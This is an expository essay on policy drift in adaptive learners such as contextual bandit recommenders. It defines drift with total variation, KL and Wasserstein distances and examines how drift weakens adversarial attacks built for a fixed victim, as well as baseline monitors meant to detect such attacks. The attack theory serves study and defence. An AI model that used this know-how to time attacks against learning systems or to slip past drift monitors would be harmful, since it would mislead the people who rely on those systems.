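# Policy Drift in Adaptive Learners, and What It Does to Attacks and Monitors Built for a Fixed Target

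## Adaptive learners and the assumption of a fixed target

Policy drift is the amount by which a learning agent's behaviour changes over time. A film recommender that keeps learning from its users may suggest a given film to a given viewer with probability 0.6 one week and 0.5 the next, although the viewer and the available films are the same. This matters to anyone relying on what they learned about the recommender in the first week, such as an attacker who has worked out which inputs mislead it or an engineer who has set an alarm for unusual behaviour. Much of the theory of such attacks assumes that the attacker's knowledge of the system stays accurate.

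The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts what it does. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *adaptive learner* is an agent that keeps updating its policy while it is in use, unlike one whose developers freeze its policy before release. Many learners keep a *score* for every action, such as an estimate of the reward it will bring plus a bonus for uncertainty, and calculate the probabilities from the scores instead of storing them. New data therefore change the policy indirectly, by changing the scores.

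### The contextual bandit, round by round

A gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts can find the best machine only by playing. In a *contextual bandit*, each play also comes with a clue, called the context. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses online advertising as an example. The context is the web page a visitor is viewing, the action is the ad to show, and the reward is a click. In a clinical trial, the context would be the patient and the action would be the treatment.

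In each round, the learner sees a context, computes a score for every action, and picks one. In the protocol of *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), it then sees the reward for that action only. The learner updates its scores, and the next context arrives. In the standard version, contexts are independent of everything that happened before, so a poor choice reduces the reward in that round and affects what the learner finds out, but it does not change which contexts come later.

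Hence the need for *exploration*. A learner that always takes the action that looks best can stay with a mediocre one for ever, because it never tried the better one often enough to find out. The bonus in the score is one cure. In UCB1, a classic rule for bandits without contexts that Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe, the score of action $j$ at round $t$ is

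$$\bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average reward from the action so far and $n_j$ the number of times the learner has tried it. Suppose that at round 1,000 one action has averaged 0.6 over 500 tries and another 0.4 over 50. Their scores come to about 0.77 and 0.93, and the learner goes for the action with the worse record, because it knows less about it.

*Regret* is the reward a learner loses by not always taking the best action. If $h(x,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and $a_t^*$ is the best action at round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

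$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_t,a_t^*)-h(x_t,a_t)\big].$$

As an example, a recommender might choose among $K=10$ items in each of $T=5{,}000$ rounds. Telikani and Gandomi (2026) used these sizes in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, where they attacked learners working on restaurant and film ratings. Each round brings one user and ten candidate items, and the context describes each user-item pair with ten numbers for the user and ten for the item. One candidate gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0. (In their experiments the rewarded item is the one the user rated badly, because their learner looks for poor ratings, but it is easier to think of it as the one item the user would like.) A recommender that picks at random would lose 0.9 per round on average, for a total regret of 4,500. One that finds the right item 60% of the time would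 have a total regret of 2,000.

To compare the recommender's policies at rounds 1,000 and 2,000, we have to give both the same user and the same ten candidates, because even a fixed policy will show different things to different users.

### Three ways of turning scores into choices

A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest score. It puts probability 1 on that action and 0 on the rest, even when the scores are close. Any exploration has to come from the scores, as it does in UCB1, or from an added rule, such as occasionally taking a random action.

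A *softmax* policy spreads the probability according to the scores. With $s(x,a)$ for the score,

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(x,a)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(s(x,b)/\kappa\big)},$$

where $\kappa$, the *temperature*, sets how much a difference in score counts. At $\kappa=1$, scores of 6 and 4 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 5.1 and 4.9 give 0.55 and 0.45. A greedy policy would treat the two cases alike. Cut the temperature to 0.1, and the narrow lead of 5.1 over 4.9 also gives 0.88 against 0.12. As the temperature falls towards zero, a softmax policy turns into a greedy one.

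*Thompson sampling* gets its randomness from the learner's uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. For example, a learner might choose between two items, one that users have liked in 3 of 10 showings and one that is new. If the learner started with a uniform belief over success rates from 0 to 1, its belief about the first item is now a Beta(4, 8) distribution, with mean 1/3, and its belief about the new item is still uniform. A uniform draw exceeds any number $v$ between 0 and 1 with probability $1-v$, so the new item is chosen with probability $1-1/3=2/3$. The learner's beliefs determine this probability, so the policy changes when they change.

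Randomised choice also has a practical use. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* explains that developers can use a log of randomised choices to evaluate policies that the learner never ran.

### Total variation distance

A measure of change needs a distance between two lists of probabilities. *Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

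The distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each action. It ranges from 0, for identical policies, to 1, for policies that have no action in common. For example, if a policy gives three items the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at one time and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) later, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. Policy drift, $D_\tau$, is the largest such distance between policies $\tau$ rounds apart.

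The number has two useful meanings. One is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of actions. "The recommender shows item 1 or item 2" has probability 0.9 under the earlier policy and 0.8 under the later one, a gap of 0.1, and no event has a larger gap. The gap is largest for the set of exactly those actions that became less likely. Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, the probability these actions lost equals the probability the others gained, so the gap is half of the total change.

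TV is also the smallest possible probability that two agents, one following each policy, act differently when their actions are drawn jointly. Such a joint draw, called a *coupling*, can link the actions in any way that leaves each agent with its own policy's probabilities. The probability that both agents take a given item is at most the smaller of the probabilities the two policies give it. Here that is 0.5 for item 1, 0.3 for item 2 and 0.1 for item 3, so the agents can agree at most 90% of the time. The best coupling reaches this limit, and in the remaining 10% of cases the earlier agent takes item 1 while the later one takes item 3.

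TV is the smallest possible probability of disagreement, and two agents that sample independently can disagree more often. Here they would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.41, and so differ 59% of the time. Two independent copies of the earlier policy would differ 54% of the time, although the distance between them is 0. Counting disagreements between two recommenders running side by side therefore doesn't measure TV.

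### Where the fixed target enters

An attacker can target an agent's observations or its training data. In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies what a trained agent observes when it makes a decision, without changing the policy or the actual state of the world. In a training-data attack, or poisoning, the attacker corrupts the rewards or records used to train the policy, which produces a different policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and addresses observation attacks. The two kinds of attack can overlap when the learner is adaptive. A falsified context can mislead the recommender in the current round and then poison the data for its next update.

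Theories of input attacks usually assume that the *victim*, the agent under attack, has a fixed policy. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacks on robot controllers begin only after the victim has fully converged. Because the victim's policy then stays fixed throughout the attack, they treat the victim as part of the attacker's environment. The attack becomes a single-agent *Markov decision process* (MDP), a decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, by rules that do not change.

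The merger takes one line of algebra, which the 2021 paper takes over from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). Let the true state be $s$, and let the attacker show the victim a false state $\hat s$. The victim acts on what it sees, the world responds from where it really is, and the next state $s'$ has probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

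The attacker's action is the choice of $\hat s$, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the date, a best attack exists under mild conditions, and the attacker can look for it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without knowing how the victim works inside. On two simulated walking robots, earlier strong attacks had brought the victim almost to a halt, while the attacks that Zhang and colleagues trained in this way made it move in the opposite direction.

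The assumption of a fixed target recurs across types of attack and years of publication. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes it for an attacker who disturbs the victim's actions, and *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a "meta-MDP" for the attacker around any given victim policy. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, freeze a defender and then train an attacker against it.

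In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to beat a fixed opponent by moving in ways that confused it. In one game the attacker never stood up and still won 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal player. Gleave and colleagues also offer the best defence of assuming a fixed target. They argue that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. That is a fair description of a self-driving car with static weights, but not of a recommender or an advertising system that learns from every click. Telikani and Gandomi call the learners they attack "inherently non-stationary".

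### When the victim goes on learning

Now give the victim's policy a date. With $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi$, the formula becomes

$$\hat p_t(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the attacker's problem can change from round to round even if the world itself stands still. The same false reading in the same state may have one set of likely consequences at round 1,000 and another at round 2,000. Researchers who study agents that learn side by side know this as the moving target problem. If the other agents do not learn, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain, methods for a single agent suffice; if they do, the guarantees behind those methods lapse. The agent need not do anything for its fortunes to change. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the point that its expected return can shift while its own policy stays put, and an attack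 that nobody has touched is in just that position. The effect also grows as agents know less about each other's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which is bad news for an attacker who sees the victim only from outside.

Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against the attacker that had been beating it, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new attackers against the updated victim, and these won at least as often as the old one had, so the further training weakened the old attack without making the victim safe. The drop is probably a poor guide to ordinary drift, because this victim was being trained to defeat one particular attack, while a recommender that gets better at predicting tastes is not.

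If the learner updates by a fixed rule, an attacker who can read its beliefs can in principle make the problem stationary again by including those beliefs in the attacker's own state. *Reinforcement Learning* describes such a construction for bandits, the belief-state MDP, in which context, action and reward together determine the next beliefs exactly. But the attacker in Telikani and Gandomi sees only contexts and choices, not the rewards or the learner's parameters, and a neural network's "beliefs" run to thousands of numbers. The practical course is to treat the policy as fixed for a limited time, and how well this works depends on how long that time can be.

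Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort opponents into those that do not adapt, those that adapt slowly (with a cap on how much the policy can change each round), and those that can change abruptly. A cap per round does not determine how far the policy moves over many rounds. If each update moves the policy by at most 0.001 in total variation, a thousand updates may cancel out and leave it where it began, or add up to a distance of 1.

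How far does a learner's policy move in a given number of rounds, and which properties of the learner determine how fast it moves? Does the policy change less as evidence accumulates, or do some learners keep changing indefinitely? If an attacker tuned an attack to the recommender of round 1,000, how much of its effectiveness remains at round 2,000, and how much can the attacker recover by re-estimating the policy or by steering what the recommender learns? Can an engineer whose alarm compares today's behaviour with a baseline from round 1,000 tell an attack from ordinary learning?

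## How policy drift is defined and measured

How far a recommender's policy moves in 100 rounds depends on which 100 rounds and which users one compares. Telikani and Gandomi take the worst case of both. For a run of $T$ rounds, they define the policy drift over a window of $\tau$ rounds as

$$D_\tau=\max_{1\le t\le T-\tau}\ \sup_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{t+\tau}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

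where $\pi_t$ is the policy at round $t$ and $\mathcal X$ is the set of possible contexts. To compute it, pick a starting round $t$, show the same context to the policies of rounds $t$ and $t+\tau$, and take the total variation distance between their action probabilities. Do this for every context and keep the largest distance. (The supremum, sup, stands in for the maximum when there are infinitely many contexts.) Then repeat the exercise for every starting round that leaves room for a full window, and again keep the largest.

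### The worst window and the worst context

Learners tend to change most at the start, when they know least, so the maximum over time often lets the first few rounds set the figure for the whole run. Suppose the recommender's policy moves by 0.6 in its first 100 rounds, and by no more than 0.02 in any window of 100 rounds after round 1,000. Then $D_{100}$ is at least 0.6, which is of little use to an attacker who arrives at round 3,000. That attacker needs the drift from a particular starting round,

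$$D_\tau(t)=\sup_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{t+\tau}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

and $D_\tau$ is the largest of these values over all $t$.

Telikani and Gandomi don't distinguish $D_\tau(t)$, the distance between the policies at rounds $t$ and $t+\tau$, from $D_\tau$, its maximum over all starting rounds. For three of the five learners they analyse, their bound on $D_\tau$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau/t}$, so it shrinks as the starting round gets later, although $D_\tau$ as they define it has no starting round. Their derivations compare the policy at round $t$ with the policy $\tau$ rounds later, so at best they bound $D_\tau(t)$. A bound on $D_\tau$ must also cover $t=1$. With a window of 100 rounds, their bound at $t=1$ is ten times the constant of proportionality, and since no distance exceeds 1, it is informative only if that constant is below 0.1.

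The supremum over contexts can be just as lopsided. If the recommendations for one user in 10,000 change completely and everyone else's stay the same, the drift is 1. For a greedy policy, the distance in each context is either 0 or 1, so $D_\tau$ is 1 if the top-scoring action changes in any possible context, even one that no user will ever bring, and 0 otherwise. When contexts consist of real numbers, even a tiny shift in the boundary between two recommendations gives a greedy learner a drift of 1.

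The worst case, or supremum, still matters because an attacker who falsifies contexts decides what the learner sees, and may choose contexts that are rare in ordinary use. A guarantee that behaviour has moved by at most 0.05 on every input also requires the supremum.

### Average drift

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, had already measured policy change with total variation distance, in agents that learn to play Atari video games. They calculate the distance in each state of the game and then average over states:

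$$\overline W(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $d$ is a distribution over states, and the result depends on it. Schaul and colleagues suggest using the states the agent visits during training, but also mention the states some fixed policy visits, or all states with equal weight. For greedy policies and equal weights, the average drift is the share of states in which the preferred action changed, which is 0.0001 in the example of the one user in 10,000.

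Average drift can never exceed the maximum, but the maximum can be large however small the average is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for KL divergence, another measure of the difference between policies, and the same proof works for total variation. If two policies differ by a fixed amount in one context and agree everywhere else, the average goes to zero as that context becomes rarer, while the maximum stays the same. A small average does limit how common large changes can be. If the average drift is 0.01, at most 10% of contexts, weighted by how often they occur, can have drifted by 0.1 or more.

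Li and colleagues study the training of language models, where the policy chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the context is the text so far. Developers often train on text that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and want to know how far the two versions can diverge before the training signal becomes misleading. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the same kind of estimate in two ways. For responses of $T$ tokens and rewards of size at most $\xi$, the error is at most $2\xi T(T-1)$ times the square of the worst-case distance. It is also at most $4\xi$ times the sum over tokens of the average distance. The second bound involves no maximum, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that controlling only the average is "provably insufficient". An average suffices here because contexts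 that the older model rarely reaches contribute little to its expected reward. The average is therefore the better guide when ordinary users supply the contexts, but it can be badly misleading when an adversary does.

### Distance travelled and distance from the start

Schaul and colleagues also add up the average change over every update from the first policy to the $P$-th:

$$\overline W(\pi_0,\pi_1)+\overline W(\pi_1,\pi_2)+\cdots+\overline W(\pi_{P-1},\pi_P).$$

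The sum of the policy changes over training has no upper limit, whereas a single jump from the first policy to the last would count as at most 1. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the sum was about 10.

Drift $D_\tau$ can fall as the window gets longer, because a policy can change and then change back. Suppose a recommender's probabilities for two items alternate between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) at every update. Each step has length 0.1, so after 1,000 updates the policy has travelled a total distance of 100 and is back at its starting point. Its drift is 0.1 over one update and 0 over two, so an attacker who re-examined it after every second update would find no change. Anyone who needs the policy to stay close *throughout* a window should therefore use the largest drift over all windows up to that length.

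The total depends on how finely one divides the learning into updates, as Schaul and colleagues warn in a footnote. In the same example, recording the policy after every second update would cut the distance travelled from 100 to 0. Totals for two learners are comparable only if an "update" means roughly the same thing in both.

Drift over short windows does give an upper limit for longer ones. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

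$$D_{\tau+\sigma}\le D_\tau+D_\sigma .$$

If a policy drifts by 0.03 every 100 rounds, the triangle inequality implies that it drifts by at most 0.3 over 1,000 rounds. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the distance between a learned policy and a fixed one by the initial distance plus the sizes of all the updates. The paper uses the term "policy drift bound" for a different result, which bounds the gap between the states a fixed policy leads to and the states the learner's successive policies lead to.

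*Tracking Drift* (2026) has a measure that looks closer to $D_\tau$. It takes the largest change over states, from one step to the next, in the optimal policy for a changing environment, where that optimal policy is a softmax policy. (It sums absolute differences without halving them, so its values are twice the total variation distance.) It therefore measures how fast the optimal policy changes, which can differ from how fast the learner's policy changes. A recommender's policy drifts while it learns users' tastes, even if those tastes, and so the optimal policy, never change. If tastes change overnight, the optimal policy changes with them, but the recommender's policy may not change until it has seen the new ratings.

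### Randomness without drift

Drift measures changes in a policy's choice probabilities, so unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of drift. A recommender that picks uniformly among ten items and never updates has zero drift, even though its choices in successive rounds differ 90% of the time. A greedy recommender, which doesn't choose randomly, can have a drift of 1 if an update changes which item it picks.

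The two are easiest to confuse in Thompson sampling, because one might mistake each round's set of drawn values for a new policy. In the earlier example, the learner picks the new item over the tried one with probability 2/3. If its beliefs stay frozen, its drift is 0, even though its choices in two successive rounds differ with probability $2\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac13$, or about 44%.

Telikani and Gandomi correctly define the Thompson sampler's policy as the probability that each action has the highest draw. They then bound the expected drift and explain the expectation as an average over the sampling. But the policy already averages over the current round's draws, so there is nothing left to average in that round. An expectation still makes sense because earlier draws determined which items the learner tried, and so what it learned. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same users can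 therefore drift by different amounts.

### How small differences compound

A drift of 0.05 sounds minor, but over a long series of actions it can add up to very different behaviour. Put an earlier and a later version of an agent in two copies of the same world, starting in the same state. Suppose that their policies differ by at most $D$ in every state, and link their random choices by the best coupling. Link the randomness of the two worlds as well, so that the same action in the same state has the same result. The agents then take the same first action with probability at least $1-D$. If they do, they arrive in the same state, and again agree with probability at least $1-D$. They act identically for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-D)^H$, and so the distance between the distributions of their whole trajectories is at most

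$$1-(1-D)^H.$$

With $D=0.05$ and $H=20$, the agents behave identically throughout with probability at least 0.36, and the distance between trajectories is at most 0.64. Summing $D$ over the steps would give a limit of $20\times0.05=1$, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

The multiplication works only because $D$ covers every state the agents might reach. Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in half of all episodes the agents always differ at the first step and never at the second, and that in the other half they never differ at the first and always differ at the second. The average distance is 0.5 at each step, so multiplying would give agreement at both steps in a quarter of episodes, but the agents never agree at both. Adding still works with averages over the states the earlier agent visits.

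*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) constructs two cases showing that, when steps are independent, the distance can reach the 0.64 limit but can also be much smaller. In the first, the earlier policy never takes a certain action and the later policy takes it 5% of the time. Over 20 steps, the later policy takes the action at least once with probability 0.64. A single appearance proves that the policy has changed, so the distance equals that probability. In the second, both policies choose between two actions, and the probability of one rises from 0.475 to 0.525. The distance per step is again 0.05, but both actions are common under either policy, so only a shift in how often each occurs can reveal the change. Over 20 steps, the distance is at most 0.22.

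So the distance per step does not determine the distance over many steps. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, show that when each of $H$ independent steps has distance $D$, the total lies between $D\sqrt H$ and $DH$, up to constant factors and a ceiling of 1, and that both ends are attainable. They also recall that if an observer sees the actions and has to guess which of two equally likely policies produced them, the best possible guess is right with probability $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total distance. That probability is 82% in Kontorovich's case with the new action and at most 61% in the case with the tilt.

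In a bandit, a disagreement between two agents affects only one round, because the next context doesn't depend on the action taken. In a sequential task, a disagreement may put the agents in different states for the rest of the task. $D$ then no longer limits how differently they act, because it compares the policies only in the same state. For this reason, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to changes early in a language model's response, since they affect more of the text that follows.

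The worst-case formula becomes useless over thousands of steps. In a worked example by Li and colleagues, the largest distance at any token is 0.005 and a response has 4,096 tokens. The formula then guarantees only about a one-in-a-billion probability that the responses are identical, even though the distance between whole responses in the example is 0.05. In such a case, the distance at most tokens is far smaller than the largest one.

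### Estimating drift from observed actions

A developer who has saved both versions of a policy can compare the probabilities they assign to actions in the same contexts. Schaul and colleagues made a similar comparison between two copies of an agent's network one update apart, using batches of the agent's past experience. An outsider who sees only actions has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action occurs, and sampling error in those estimates makes even an unchanged policy appear to drift.

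Suppose someone records $n$ actions in a given context before the window and $n$ after it, and the policy has not changed. For an action with probability $p$, the difference between the two observed frequencies has mean 0 and variance $2p(1-p)/n$. If $n$ is fairly large the difference is roughly normal, and the average size of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/(\pi n)}$. Half the sum over all actions is the expected apparent distance:

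$$\sum_a\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{\pi n}}\,,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\pi n}}\ \text{ if all $K$ actions are equally likely.}$$

If two samples of 100 actions come from the same uniform policy over ten items, the policy appears to have moved by 0.17. Reducing this error to 0.02 takes about 7,200 actions in each sample. The error is largest for a uniform policy. With 100 actions in each sample, it is about 0.06 when one item has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, and zero for a greedy policy.

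Sampling more contexts does not remove the bias. Distances cannot be negative, so the errors do not cancel, and averaging over 1,000 contexts with 100 actions each still gives 0.17. Taking the maximum over contexts, as $D_\tau$ requires, makes the bias worse because it selects the highest estimate. Other estimators can do somewhat better than comparing raw frequencies. According to *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (2014), learning a distribution over $S$ outcomes takes a number of samples proportional to $S$, while estimating the distance between two such distributions takes on the order of $S/\ln S$.

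Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, use a permutation test to check whether an apparent change is larger than chance would produce. They pool the two samples, repeatedly split the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and recompute the distance each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. The test needs no formula for the noise and works with any distance. But for a learner that updates every round, the hypothesis of no change is usually false, and with enough data the test will reject it however small the drift, so the size of the change has to be assessed separately.

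In practice the same context seldom recurs 100 times. Pooling actions from all users gives a larger sample but can hide drift completely. If a recommender used to show thrillers to one half of its users and comedies to the other half, and now does the reverse, the overall frequencies are unchanged even though the policy has moved by 1 in every context. Pooling can also make a change in the mix of users look like drift when the policy has not changed.

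Logs that contain probabilities as well as actions allow another route. With $r(a)$ for the later probability of an action divided by the earlier one, Qi and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{earlier policy}}\big[\,|r(a)-1|\,\big].$$

When a policy goes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the ratios of new to old probability are 5/6, 1 and 2. Depending on which action is sampled, a single observation estimates the total variation distance as 0.08, 0 or 0.5, and only the average over many samples approaches the true value of 0.1. Qi and colleagues object on these grounds to PPO, a widely used training algorithm that limits updates based on the ratio for each sampled action. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond PPO's usual limits, yet its probability has changed by less than 0.01. A token that falls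 from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which can be within the limits even though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens.

### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence between two policies to bound their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a move from $p=(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $q=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.040, so the bound is 0.14, while the true distance is 0.1. In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.047, so one has to state the direction.

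KL divergence adds up exactly over a series of steps. If each step contributes at most $\delta$, the distance between trajectories of $H$ steps is at most $\sqrt{H\delta/2}$. In Kontorovich's case with the tilt from 0.475 to 0.525, each step contributes 0.005, so the bound over 20 steps is 0.22, much tighter than the 0.64 that total variation gives. In the case with the new action, KL divergence does worse than total variation. Measured from the earlier policy to the later one, it gives a bound of 0.72. In the other direction it is infinite, because the later policy takes an action that the earlier one never took.

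KL divergence works better for long trajectories when both policies give every action a reasonable probability. It is useless for greedy policies because any change of action makes it infinite. Li and colleagues calculate a limit from each measure and use the smaller one.

*Wasserstein distance* takes account of how different the actions are. Where total variation distance is the smallest probability that two coupled agents act differently, Wasserstein distance is the smallest expected *cost* of their differences, for a cost $c(a,b)$ that someone has to choose:

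$$W(p,q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb E\big[c(a,b)\big].$$

The Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance if any two different actions are treated as 1 apart. For actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, it is more useful to set the distance between two actions to the difference between their values. If a robot that always steered at 10 degrees starts always steering at 10.1, the Wasserstein distance is then 0.1 degrees, while the total variation distance is 1, as it would be for a switch to any other angle.

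Liu and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because it is symmetric and still measures how far apart two distributions are when they do not overlap. They apply it to numerical summaries of whole stretches of play, including states and rewards, to detect changes in the environment. Their measure can therefore change even when the policy does not. Policy drift excludes this case because it compares both policies in the same context.

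Having to choose a cost function is also the weakness of Wasserstein distance for judging attacks. Suppose an attacker wants the recommender to show one particular thriller, and it now shows a nearly identical one instead. With a cost function based on similarity, the Wasserstein distance is close to 0 even though the attack has failed completely.

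## How a change in scores becomes a change in actions

When a learner updates, its scores change, and its choice rule turns the new scores into new probabilities. How far the policy moves depends on the rule as well as on the update. The *score shift*, $\delta$, is the most that any action's score changes over the window, in any context:

$$\delta=\sup_{x}\max_a\,|s_{t+\tau}(x,a)-s_t(x,a)|.$$

The size of a change in scores depends on how fast the learner's estimates settle, but we can calculate the effect on actions for any given size. A shift of 0.1 in the scores changes the action probabilities of a softmax policy at temperature 1 by at most 0.05, but it can change those of a greedy policy by 1.

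### Softmax policies

Take one context, and let $A$ be the set of actions that became more likely over the window. If $A$ had total probability $P$ at the start and $Q$ at the end, the total variation distance is $Q-P$. A softmax policy gives each action a weight of $\exp(s/\kappa)$. The change that helps $A$ most is for every score in $A$ to rise by $\delta$ and every other score to fall by $\delta$. That multiplies the weights in $A$ by $e^{\delta/\kappa}$ and divides the others by the same factor, so the odds of choosing from $A$ grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\kappa}$:

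$$\frac{Q}{1-Q}\le e^{2\delta/\kappa}\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The difference $Q-P$ is largest when $P$ and $Q$ lie at equal distances on either side of one half, which happens at $P=1/(1+e^{\delta/\kappa})$. Substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{2\kappa}\Big)\le\frac{\delta}{2\kappa}.$$

(The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small, and levels off at 1 as x grows.) Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove this bound for language models, where the scores belong to tokens.

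For a recommender with ten items, $\kappa=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 0.05. The recommender reaches it if five items start with probability 0.095 each and the other five with 0.105, and the two groups then swap probabilities.

A softmax policy changes only when scores change relative to one another, because adding the same amount to every score has no effect on a softmax. If every exploration bonus shrinks by 0.1, for example, $\delta$ is 0.1 but the policy doesn't change. Wu and Xu therefore state their bound in terms of the *span*, the largest change in score minus the smallest, counting falls as negative. The distance is at most $\tanh(\text{span}/4\kappa)$. Substituting the largest possible span, $2\delta$, gives the formula above. If only one action's score changes, the span is $\delta$ and the bound drops to about 0.025.

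### Does the number of actions matter?

Telikani and Gandomi have a lemma for the same step, and their bound grows with the number of actions $K$. The lemma states that a softmax policy drifts by at most $(K-1)\delta$, while its proof gives $(K-1)\delta/2\kappa$. With ten items, temperature $\kappa=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.45, but the true maximum is 0.05. Both are valid at that temperature, though they are 18 and 9 times too large. For a recommender with 1,000 items, the stated bound would be informative only if no score moved by more than about 0.001.

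The lemma also omits the temperature, because Telikani and Gandomi assume that the scores already include it. The lemma's limit is therefore too small when it is applied to raw scores at a low temperature. For ten items with $\kappa=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.09, but the policy can move by 0.46.

Their proof starts from the correct derivatives. Raising an action's own score increases its probability at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))/\kappa$, and raising the score of another action $b$ reduces it at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)/\kappa$. If every score can move by $\delta$, the probability of action $a$ changes by at most $2\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))\,\delta/\kappa$, to first order. Half the sum over all actions is

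$$\frac{\delta}{\kappa}\Big(1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2\Big)\le\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\frac{\delta}{\kappa},$$

or 0.09 in the example. So the factor $K-1$ doesn't follow from the derivatives in the proof. It disappears once one uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The sum is still nearly twice the true maximum, because it treats each action in turn as the one whose score rises while all the others fall, and that cannot happen to ten actions at once. With two actions, the constant in the proof is $1/2\kappa$, which is exactly right, and it gets worse with each action added.

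A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant for the softmax is $1/2\kappa$, where many earlier works had assumed $1/\kappa$, and that no smaller constant works. This holds in every $\ell_p$ norm. These norms are different ways to measure the size of a list of changes. For example, the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest absolute change, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes.

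But Nair measures scores and probabilities in the same norm. For drift we need two different norms, because the score shift is a maximum over actions and total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Converting between the norms makes the bound depend on $K$ again. In the example, Nair's result in the $\ell_\infty$ norm implies that no single probability changes by more than 0.05. Ten such changes add up to 0.5, and half of that is 0.25, five times the true maximum. Using the $\ell_1$ norm also gives 0.25.

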